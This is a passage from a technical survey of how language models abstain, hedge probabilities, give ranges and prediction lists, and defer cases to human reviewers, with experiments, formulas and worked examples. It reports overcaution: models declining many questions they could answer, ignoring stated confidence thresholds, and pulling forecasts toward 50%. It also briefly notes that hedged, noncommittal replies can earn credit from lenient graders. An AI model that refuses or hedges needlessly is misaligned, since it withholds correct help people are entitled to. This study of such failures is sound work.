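| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 6% | 5% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 10% | 8% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Average of twelve | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

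On average, the extra line had a far larger effect than the threshold. Without the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% even lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, although a stricter threshold should raise it. Under the same conditions, on 40% of the questions, one model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one.

Other changes in wording also affected how often the model abstained. At the 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when it did not know, without giving a threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

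With the extra line, the models declined an average of 93% of questions at the 50% threshold, 91% at 75% and 92% at 90%. Moon compared these rates with those from a threshold applied outside the model. This method asks the model whether its own answer is true, uses labelled answers to convert the response into a calibrated probability, and releases the answer only if the probability is high enough. It declined 54%, 83% and 96% of questions at the same three thresholds. By comparison, the models with the extra line were about as cautious as they should be at the 90% threshold but far too cautious at 50%, because their abstention rate hardly changed. Someone who saw only the 91% average could mistake it for prudence.

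At the 50% threshold, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. Out of 500 questions, the outside threshold released roughly 163 right answers and 67 wrong ones, for a score of about 96. The models with the extra line gave about 29 right answers and 6 wrong ones, for a score of about 23. But the outside threshold had the advantage of labels from the same set of questions. When Moon calibrated it on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, it scored worse at the 75% threshold than always abstaining.

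Poor self-knowledge explains only part of the models' behaviour. In another test, Moon told each model the probability that its answer was correct and asked it to answer or abstain based on a confidence threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve models averaged 0.04. Two larger models did better, with Phi-4 scoring 0.31 and Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

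Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to obey thresholds, using examples at 50% and 90%. At an untrained threshold of 75%, the model answered 1% of questions. When the irrelevant instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" was placed before the question, it answered more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but it still answered 93% of the questions when the same instruction was added.

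Moon tested only small models on short factual questions. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, was similarly insensitive to penalties. They told it that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4, so answering was worthwhile only if it was more than 70% likely to be right. After each abstention they asked for its best guess, so they could count how many right answers it had withheld.

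Raising the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 should have made the model answer only when it was at least 99.4% sure, but its behaviour barely changed. It withheld 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 48% before, and still gave about 90% of its right ones. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 had a much larger effect. The model then withheld 78% of its wrong answers and 32% of its right ones, but it should have abstained every time, because abstaining now earned 40 points and a right answer only 1.

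Moon's models, by contrast, barely reacted to a larger reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that the two results are consistent if the presence of a reward matters more than its size. That would explain why a prompt can make a model abstain often but still give an organisation little control over the threshold for abstaining.

Telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain had even less predictable results. Zong and colleagues found that this instruction reduced the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 29%. Its error rate fell from 53% to 22%, but it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. With the same instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of questions and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

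Asking the model to state its confidence reduced excess abstention. The full I-CALM prompt combines the points, a request for a confidence figure and a short list of principles about honesty and evidence. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions with this prompt and 25% when Zong and colleagues removed the confidence figure. Simply ranking this model's answers by stated confidence and keeping the top 56% worked slightly better, with an error rate of 32% compared with 36% for the full prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the error rate was 52% with the full prompt and 57% with ranking.

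### Confidence as a cause of abstention

If stated penalties have so little effect, something else must determine which questions a model declines. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. The models first had to choose one of the four. They then saw the questions again with a fifth option, abstaining, and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

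GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 637 questions right when it had to choose an answer. When a fifth option let it decline, it got 300 right and 134 wrong and declined 566. The option therefore removed 229 wrong answers and 337 right ones. If abstaining has no downside, this is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%, so it was not much better than chance at choosing which questions to decline.

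GPT-4o's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the four answer options, predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty or the availability of relevant information on Wikipedia did. Nobody had given the model a confidence threshold, but it behaved as if it had a strict one, and was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

To test whether low confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished confident answers from unconfident ones, then strengthened or weakened that pattern while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0% of the time when they raised it. This is strong evidence of a causal link, at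 least in this model.

The same experiment shows why such abstentions often fall on the wrong questions. When Gemma declined an additional 60% of the questions, its accuracy on those it answered rose only about five percentage points, from 54% to 59%, so its risk-coverage curve was nearly flat. The models' verbal confidence ratings also helped predict which questions they declined, even though these ratings were worse than the option probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model can therefore act consistently on its confidence and still withhold many correct answers.

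Kumaran and colleagues next told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was very cautious even at low thresholds. Moon notes that it declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so almost none of those abstentions followed the instruction. By the researchers' fitted estimate, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%.

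The prompt may have contributed to this. It described abstaining as asking an "oracle" for advice, which makes abstaining more attractive than it would be if nobody could help. Gemma hardly abstained with that prompt until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate.

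The models also differed greatly in how often they abstained when no threshold was stated. In the experiment with the fifth option, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model declined 82% of the questions, Gemma 27% and Llama 3.1 70B only 4%. DeepSeek's model answered 677 of the 1,000 questions correctly when it had to answer and 138 when it could abstain, so it gave up 539 right answers to avoid 281 wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that each model has learned its own implicit balance between errors and abstentions, but leave open whether training on human feedback or some other stage is responsible.

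### Hedged replies

These figures are easiest to interpret when a model has to choose a numbered option, because in free text it can avoid committing itself without saying that it is abstaining. With Moon's plain threshold rule, the language model grader classed about 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those did not say so in the first sentence. For three of the four model families, nearly all the abstentions lacked that opening statement. For one experimental model, the grader classed 20% of replies as abstentions, compared with 1% under a rule based on explicit statements.

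During training, a model can earn reward by being vague if the grader sometimes gives credit for hedged replies that never settle on an answer. Che and colleagues warn that such credit weakens the incentive to report confidence accurately, though they limit their claims to answers that a program can mark. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes a related problem in tests that use language models as judges: the judges sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct. Neither work measures how much hedging such grading produces.

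### Too much and too little abstention in one model

The questions in all these experiments had answers. AbstentionBench found in 2025 that models tend to make the opposite mistake when a question has no answer: they answer when they should abstain. *When Confidence Fails* removed the correct option from medical exam questions, and the five models it tested chose "insufficient information" only 16% to 38% of the time.

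GPT-5 had both faults. On the original questions it was right 83% of the time and its average confidence was 81%, so it was slightly underconfident. When the correct option was removed, it detected this in only 19% of cases, and its average confidence was still 69%. Warnings about missing information did not help much. On the original questions, even the strongest warning lowered its average confidence by only about one percentage point.

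The test may exaggerate the failure. It removed the correct option but left the description of each case intact, so "none of the above" was often a more accurate choice than "insufficient information". A doctor might well know the answer and hesitate to say that information was missing. The result is better evidence that models will pick a poor option when no good one is available.

GPT-4o declined 57% of the factual questions that Kumaran and colleagues gave it, all of which had a correct option, but only 38% of the medical questions that had none. The two rates do not measure the same tendency, because the subjects and prompts were different and one prompt openly encouraged caution. Neither rate describes how cautious GPT-4o is in general.

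One likely reason is that deciding whether a question can be answered is a different task from deciding whether one's own answer is right. A model's probabilities for the listed options show how those options compare with one another, so if the correct one is removed, the best of the rest can still stand out. *When Confidence Fails* suggests that training adds to the problem because models mostly learn from tasks that have an answer, which is plausible, but the study did not test it.

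Adjusting a single answer threshold cannot correct both needless abstention and answers to unanswerable questions. With a higher threshold, a model may decline more unanswerable questions, but it also withholds more sound answers to ordinary ones. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. A hospital or bank evaluating a model therefore needs to test it separately on questions it should answer and questions it should decline, then weight the results by how often each kind occurs in its own work.

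Developers acknowledge the risks of both answering wrongly and failing to help. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that false answers are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It adds that no model will ever be 100% accurate, since some real questions cannot be answered. Anthropic stresses in its constitution for its Claude models that failing to help usually has a downside. These positions are compatible, but neither specifies how sure a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues leave that threshold to whoever writes the prompt, and Moon's results show that a model may not act on it.

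## Probabilities too close to 50%, wide ranges and long lists

A system can answer every question and still give little guidance. For example, it might put a supplier's chance of going bankrupt this year at 55% when the evidence supports 85%. Forecasting is a good place to look for this hedging because each question eventually resolves to yes or no, so researchers can check the probabilities against what happened.

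### Forecasts pulled towards the middle

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described an early system that came close to the accuracy of human forecasting crowds. It searched the news, had two versions of GPT-4 make six forecasts and combined them. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149.

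On the questions set aside for development, the system beat the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70% (0.199 against 0.246), but did worse when the crowd was nearly certain. Halawi and colleagues think the likely reason is that the system rarely gave low probabilities, and they suggest that safety training had taught the model to hedge. They give an example of the model's reasoning to illustrate this explanation, but they did not test it.

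Their own results give a reason for doubt, because the system was well calibrated overall, with only some underconfidence near 0% and 100%, and standard recalibration methods did not improve its scores. A forecaster who gives 20% where the crowd gives 3% may know less than the crowd and be reporting that uncertainty correctly.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models pull forecasts towards 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. The paper describes a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs in which several agents search the news and forecast independently, and a supervising agent then resolves their disagreements.

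Their appendix gives two examples from OpenAI's o3 model. One question was whether a swimming world record would survive another month. The model estimated that a record which had stood for 14 years had only about a 0.13% chance of falling in any given week. It then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge" against the Paris Olympics and some remote possibilities. The record survived. Some caution was reasonable with the Olympics about to begin, and if the right forecast was 99%, answering 97% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score.

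The other question asked whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. The model cited a rise in about 61% of past months, then lowered its initial estimate from 62% to 60%. The index rose, but one rise cannot show that 60% was too low. The examples illustrate hedging, but the better evidence comes from the results when the researchers moved a large number of forecasts away from 50%.

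### Platt scaling

Platt scaling corrects probabilities after a model has produced them. It works on log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The correction is

logit(p′) = a · logit(p) + b

Values of a above 1 move forecasts away from 50%, and values below 1 move them towards 50%. The number b shifts every forecast in the same direction, which helps when a system's forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

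A forecast of 0.70 has odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, and the logarithm of those odds is 0.847. With a = 1.73 and b = 0, multiplying the logarithm by 1.73 gives 1.466, which corresponds to odds of 4.33 and a probability of 0.81. The same settings leave 50% unchanged, raise 60% to 67% and raise 95% to 99.4%.

Suppose events that get a forecast of 0.70 actually happen 81% of the time. The expected Brier scores are then

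forecast of 0.70: 0.81 × 0.30² + 0.19 × 0.70² = 0.166

forecast of 0.81: 0.81 × 0.19² + 0.19 × 0.81² = 0.154

If the events happen 81% of the time, correcting the forecast from 70% to 81% improves the score by 0.012, the square of the 0.11 difference. If they happen only 70% of the time, the original forecast was right and the correction makes the score worse by the same amount. The correction helps only if the events happen more than 75.5% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

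Alur and colleagues used a = √3, or about 1.73, a value Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed in theoretical work on combining forecasts. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, this value improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.1110. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and of 60% to 80%. Changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

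The gain is good evidence that these forecasts were too close to 50%, but it does not show why. Alur and colleagues suggest training on human feedback as a likely cause but do not test this. Averaging forecasts can have the same effect. Suppose two agents start at 50%, each find an independent piece of evidence, and each move to 70%. Someone with both pieces should forecast about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%.

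The superforecasters' results fit this second explanation. Alur and colleagues found that the superforecasters' median forecasts would also have scored better after scaling, and that the best value of a was 1.72. Superforecasters don't go through the training that language models do, so averaging may account for part of the underconfidence that seems to come from the models themselves.

### Gains and overcorrection in 2026

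Some later models gained even more from scaling. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), scaling improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 0.157 to 0.139 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.158 to 0.142 for Qwen3-32B. Claude's calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.104 to 0.034. Scaling keeps forecasts in the same order, so it did not change how well each model ranked likely events above unlikely ones.

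Some of these gains must have come from b, which corrects a lean towards one answer, rather than from undoing hedging. The share of Claude's forecasts on the correct side of 50% rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, and scaling with b = 0 never moves a forecast across 50%. The direction of the lean differs between models. In the scientific forecasting tests in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-4o leaned towards "no" and GPT-5.4 towards "yes".

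Scaling can also improve forecasts that were never hedged. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that scaling cut the Brier scores of four models without special training for the task by 0.077 to 0.102. One of them, Qwen3 with its reasoning switched off, scored 0.2315 afterwards, so it must have scored above 0.30 before. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. A forecaster whose only fault is hedging always beats 0.25, because its forecasts are on the right side of 50%, so Qwen3's main fault must have been overconfidence or a strong lean toward one answer.

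*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which shares a lead author with the AIA Forecaster report, reports the clearest case of overcorrection. It applied the same √3 scaling to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with access to news. On 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Both the model and the questions had changed since the earlier test, so it is unclear which made the difference.

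Scaling also made the forecasts less consistent with one another. If a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the total is 120%. Scaling raises each forecast to 67% and the total to 134%. Yuan and colleagues found that the squared error on such pairs rose from 0.047 to 0.076.

Averaging ten runs improved the score to 0.1417, and their own method did slightly better, at 0.1375. For each question, it generates related ones, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%, and has GPT-5.1 forecast them all. A smaller model trained for the purpose then revises the forecasts together, using the reasoning behind them. Without that reasoning, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

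Other recent results are also mixed. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found no clear overall gain from scaling for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but small gains for Kimi K2.5. Kimi's gains were about twice as large when it could not see a crowd forecast to anchor it. In football, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged the forecasts of seven model versions and found no consistent bias in either direction. All six models in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* were overconfident on yes-or-no questions and on predicted dates.

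One fixed number therefore cannot correct hedging across language models. The models have also become much better forecasters. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters on 99 questions and found no statistically significant difference. The professionals had clearly won in the second quarter of 2025. An organisation that uses such forecasts can estimate a and b from its own resolved questions, test them on other resolved questions, and repeat this whenever the model changes. The values may still not transfer to new questions. When Alur and colleagues estimated them on an older set of questions, more than 40% of the improvement disappeared.

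Training can make the correction almost unnecessary. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, scaling improved the scores of three models trained for the task by only 0.001 to 0.007. The choice of training reward also matters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained the same model with five rewards, each of which is highest on average when the model reports its honest probabilities. The model trained on the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident errors, had the lowest calibration error, while the one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and the best ranking.

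Some developers deliberately build in a small hedge. Murphy's system limits submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%. If an event is certain, a forecast of 98% adds a penalty of only 0.0004 to the Brier score, and under a logarithmic score the limit prevents one bad error from outweighing many good forecasts. The limit can do more harm when someone, such as an insurer, must distinguish a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 50 risk.

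### Underconfident intelligence analysts

Human experts can be underconfident too. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from events that would not. They were also well calibrated. Their calibration errors came mainly from expressing more uncertainty than their record justified, especially on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more for policy.

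Few of the analysts' forecasts lay between 40% and 60%. They more often gave something like 75% where 90% would have been justified. Recalibrating the forecasts substantially reduced the underconfidence without changing how the analysts worked. Their greater caution on important questions might reflect fear of blame, but their motives cannot be inferred from the forecasts alone.

In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on forecasting, argue that training for analysts warns against overconfidence and almost ignores underconfidence. They worry that general warnings will mostly make analysts less willing to commit, which would make their assessments less informative to the people who rely on them. In their view, a correction must be based on the direction and size of the existing bias. The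 failure of √3 scaling on GPT-5.1 is the same problem in reverse, because the scaling corrected for underconfidence in forecasts that did not need it.

### Ranges: hit rate and width

When the answer is a quantity, such as next month's sales, a system can express doubt by giving a range. A wider range has a higher hit rate, meaning it contains the truth more often, but it is less useful for planning. A forecaster judged only by hit rate can score well by always giving a huge range, such as zero to a billion, and one judged only by width can score well by giving ranges that are too narrow.

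The interval score, which Winkler introduced in 1972, penalises both faults. For a range from L to U, it is

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × miss

Here "miss" is the distance by which the truth falls outside the range, or zero if it falls inside, and α is the share of outcomes the forecaster allows to fall outside. For a 90% range, α is 0.1 and each unit of miss adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better. *FinBench* (2026), a test of financial forecasting that uses this score for 80% ranges, calls the two faults "cowardice" and "recklessness".

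Suppose one system forecasts that a patient will stay in hospital for 1 to 30 days and another forecasts 4 to 9 days, both as 90% ranges. If the patient stays 6 days, the scores are 29 and 5. If the patient stays 12 days, the scores are 29 and 65, because the narrow range misses by 3 days, which adds 60 to its score. If all its misses were by 3 days, the narrow range would have the lower, and therefore better, average score as long as it missed in fewer than 40% of cases.

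The best range, which may be neither of these, leaves a 5% chance on each side. Extending the upper end by one day always adds 1 to the score, but it subtracts 20 if the patient stays at least that long, so the extension is worthwhile if the chance of such a stay is above 5%. The same applies at the lower end. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore has no reason to add extra width for safety.

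On this kind of task, language models tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions drawn from news reports, such as the size of that year's shortfall in the silver supply. The models could search a collection of earlier articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the correct answer most often, at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2's least often, at 61.5%. The figure was 74.6% for GPT-5.1, whose probabilities did not improve when moved further from 50%.

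All the models gave wider ranges on questions where their estimates were further off, but they didn't widen them enough, especially for large quantities. Most models' ranges contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000.

Wide ranges can still miss the answer. Qin and Andriushchenko scored the ranges on a logarithmic scale, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for thousands and for millions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a hit rate of 68.0% and a relatively poor score, which they attribute to wide ranges that often failed to contain the answer. Widening the ranges further would raise the hit rate but make them even less useful, so the model needs better estimates.

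People sometimes prefer a narrow range that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, gave participants pairs of estimates along with the correct answer and asked which estimate was better. In one example, the US federal government had spent $22.5 billion on education in a year, and the estimates were $18 to $20 billion and $20 to $40 billion. Most participants preferred the first, although only the second contained the correct answer.

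They explained such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In their model, people judge an estimate by

|truth − midpoint| / width + k × ln(width)

where a lower value is better and k is the weight they put on precision. The narrow estimate comes to 1.75 + 0.69k and the wide one to 0.375 + 3.0k, so the narrow one is preferable once k exceeds about 0.6.

This preference is reasonable. Someone who budgets using the midpoint would be off by $3.5 billion with the narrow estimate and by $7.5 billion with the wide one. If the forecasters offered 50% ranges, the narrow estimate also has the better interval score, 12 against 20. If they offered 90% ranges, it has the worse score, 52 against 20, because the penalty for a miss grows with the stated confidence. A range that narrowly misses the true value can still be good guidance, but it is dangerous for someone who treats its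 ends as limits, as an engineer might when deciding how high to build a flood wall.

A preference for narrow ranges also gives developers a commercial reason to avoid wide ones. If the people who rate a model's answers share this preference, training the model on their ratings might make its ranges too narrow, but this is conjecture.

### Lists of possible answers

When the answer is a category, such as a diagnosis, a system can give a prediction set instead of a single answer. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. It can be added to any classifier that gives each possible answer a probability, even if those probabilities are not calibrated.

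Suppose a hospital wants lists that contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time. It takes 99 diagnosed cases that were not used to train the classifier and records the probability the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis in each case. It then sets the cutoff at the 90th highest of these probabilities, which might be 8%. For each new patient, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8%.

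The guarantee depends on the new patient resembling the earlier ones. If so, when the probability given to the new patient's correct diagnosis is ranked with those given to the 99 earlier patients' correct diagnoses, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In at least 90 of those places it reaches the cutoff, which puts the correct diagnosis on the list.

Hard cases get long lists because the classifier spreads its probability over many answers. If it gives three diagnoses 95%, 3% and 2%, only one passes an 8% cutoff. If it gives seven diagnoses 30%, 22%, 16%, 12%, 9%, 6% and 5%, five pass. In the extreme case, the list contains every possible answer and is effectively an abstention.

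Long lists result from a high required hit rate, a classifier that separates the answers poorly, or cases that are truly ambiguous, so they are not necessarily a sign of underconfidence. If all the classifier's probabilities were too low but in the right order across cases, the cutoff would fall too and the lists would stay the same. Accepting more misses or improving the classifier would shorten the lists, but Platt scaling of the kind used for forecasts would not.

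The guarantee also applies only to the average. If 800 easy cases have a hit rate of 96% and 200 hard ones have a hit rate of 66%, the overall rate is 90%. A doctor who applies the 90% figure to a hard case would overestimate how reliable the list is.

### Whether lists help people decide

A list helps only if the person can choose well from it. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri et al., 2023) presents a system in which the expert must pick an answer from the list. Raising the hit rate, which is the share of lists that contain the correct answer, also makes the lists longer and the choice harder. The following invented figures illustrate the effect for an expert who is right 80% of the time without help.

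| Hit rate of the list | Average length | Expert right when the list contains the answer | Expert right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 84% | 83.2% |
| 95% | 3 | 90% | 85.5% |
| 80% | 1.5 | 97% | 77.6% |

A designer who chose the 99% list because it seems safest would give up more than two correct answers per 100 cases. Straitouri and colleagues developed a way to find the hit rate at which experts do best. Their simulations, some of which used real people's recorded answers, suggested that the system could make experts more accurate even with a mediocre classifier. But recorded answers can't show how people behave with a list in front of them.

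*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports an experiment with live participants that compared conformal lists with fixed-length lists that had the same hit rate. Participants were more accurate with the conformal lists. A conformal list is short when the classifier's confidence is high, so its length gives people useful information about how hard the case is, which a fixed-length list can't do.

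*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang et al., 2024) also compared the lists with a single best guess. On easy images, participants with conformal lists did no better than those with the best guess or a fixed-length list, and sometimes did worse. The top answer on an easy image is usually right, so additional options mainly give people a chance to choose a wrong one. Conformal lists had some advantage on images unlike the classifier's training images, especially when the lists were short.

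The results also depend on whether people may go outside the list. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 participants, who did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could override it. This suggests that people often override a list when they shouldn't. But if the list omits the correct answer, people who must choose from it are certain to be wrong, including those who would have been right alone. In medicine, such a rule would be hard to defend to a patient it harmed, even if it reduced errors overall.

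Restricting people's choices has also helped in tasks other than labelling images. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. Some could choose only from actions that an AI agent had shortlisted. These players scored about 30% higher than people without help and slightly higher than the agent alone. The people therefore added something the agent lacked, which they could not have done if it had given them only one action.

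The value of a list of possible diagnoses depends on what the doctor already believed, as well as on the list's length. A list of twelve is a great help to a doctor who began with 200 rare diseases, and even a list of nine helps if it leaves out the wrong diagnosis the doctor was about to make. A list of two is no help to a doctor who had already narrowed the case down to the same two. Designers therefore need to measure how accurate people are with and without the list, because they can't tell from its hit rate or average length whether it helps.

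A system can withhold lists that are too long to be useful. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar and colleagues (2022) found that people did better with conformal lists than with a single best guess, but that some lists were very long. They had the system defer some cases to the person, which allowed shorter lists on the rest. Participants found these lists more useful, but they had to decide the deferred cases without any help from the system.

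## Handing cases to people who have limited time

Deferral reduces errors only if reviewers stay below the break-even error rate, and it helps only if they get to the case in time. An ordinary answer threshold ignores both conditions because it stays the same regardless of who is on duty or how many cases are waiting. Researchers have tried to make deferral depend on the reviewer's skill and, more recently, workload.

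### Training the model and the deferral rule together

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer, which trains a system on the combined errors of the model and the person it works with. Training minimises the sum, over all the training cases, of

(1 − s) × ℓ(truth, model's answer) + s × ℓ(truth, person's answer)

Here s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers, and ℓ is the loss from a wrong answer. A system with a fixed penalty for abstaining has the same objective, except that a constant replaces the person's loss. Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case. A fixed threshold therefore assumes that the reviewer is equally good on every case.

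One example is a model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, that is unreliable on tumours without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less reliable on them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the ideal rule when all errors count equally: defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about one scan and the doctor has a 50% chance, while on a second scan the model has a 92% chance and the doctor 97%. The system should answer the first and defer the second. A system that deferred whenever the model's chance of being right was below 80% would do the reverse.

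A developer could apply this rule by training the model alone and estimating the doctor's accuracy separately. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything, because it uses its limited capacity on cases the doctor would handle anyway. In a hypothetical example, a clinician is right on 98% of 600 routine cases but only 70% of 400 unusual ones. The last column shows the total when the clinician takes the routine cases and the model takes the rest.

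| Model | Routine cases right | Unusual cases right | Total right, model alone | Total right, with clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 85% | 75% | 810 | 888 |
| Trained with the clinician | 60% | 90% | 720 | 948 |

The jointly trained model performs worse than the ordinary model on its own, but better when it works with a clinician. If no clinician is free to take the routine cases, it gets 90 fewer cases right than the ordinary model would.

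Joint training needs a record of the person's decisions on cases with known answers. It also needs a smooth substitute for the number of errors, because that number changes in jumps and gives the training procedure no direction to follow. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer and use the loss

−log p(correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

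The first term of the loss rewards the model for putting probability on the correct answer, and the second rewards it for deferring cases that the person got right. A proof shows that minimizing this loss gives the ideal rule when data is unlimited and the model is fully flexible, but real training meets neither condition.

### How a charge for deferral can weaken the model

A developer may also want to add a fixed penalty for each deferral, like the review cost w in the earlier threshold formula. But Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) found in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that building this penalty into the standard losses can make the model itself worse.

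In their version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, a charge of c adds the term

c × Σ −log p(answer)

The sum covers every possible answer, so training now rewards the model for giving some probability to all of them. Suppose a case has 100 possible answers, and the correct one is certain but the person gets it wrong. The ideal output is 100% for the correct answer without the added penalty, but with an added penalty of 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for an error, it is 10% for the correct answer and about 0.9% for each of the others.

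The correct answer still ranks first, so this would be harmless with unlimited data. With limited data, the model often confuses the correct answer with another because the gap between them is small. It then underfits, performing poorly even on its training examples. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, Narasimhan and colleagues found that as the penalty for deferring rose, a small classifier's training accuracy fell and its probabilities became more evenly spread.

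Underfitting can also cause needless deferral. Suppose a well-trained model would be right on 90% of a group of cases and a reviewer on 88%, with a deferral penalty equivalent to 5 percentage points of accuracy. Deferring is then worth 83%, so the model should answer. If underfitting lowers the model's accuracy to 80%, deferring scores higher and the rule sends the whole group to the reviewer. Raising the penalty to discourage deferral and then retraining may weaken the model further.

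When the penalty for deferring was high and the systems deferred few cases, those trained with the standard losses were much less accurate than an ordinary model that never deferred. Narasimhan and colleagues avoid this by training without the penalty and applying it afterwards. In one version, the system estimates how likely the model and the person are to be wrong, and answers if the model's chance of error is lower than the person's plus the penalty. In another, they freeze the model and train only the deferral rule.

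Both versions outperformed the earlier loss functions at most settings on three image collections, especially when few cases went to the expert. The "experts" were other neural networks, so the tests are weak evidence of how either version would work with human reviewers. The version that estimates both chances of error has a practical advantage, because an operator can change the charge without retraining.

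A second cause of underfitting appears when several experts are available, even if the model isn't penalized for deferring. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a standard loss that adds a separate reward for every expert who was right. With ten experts who are each right 80% of the time, the model's target probabilities for the answers shrink to a ninth of their size, so the best answer's lead over the next falls from, for example, 85 percentage points to about 9.

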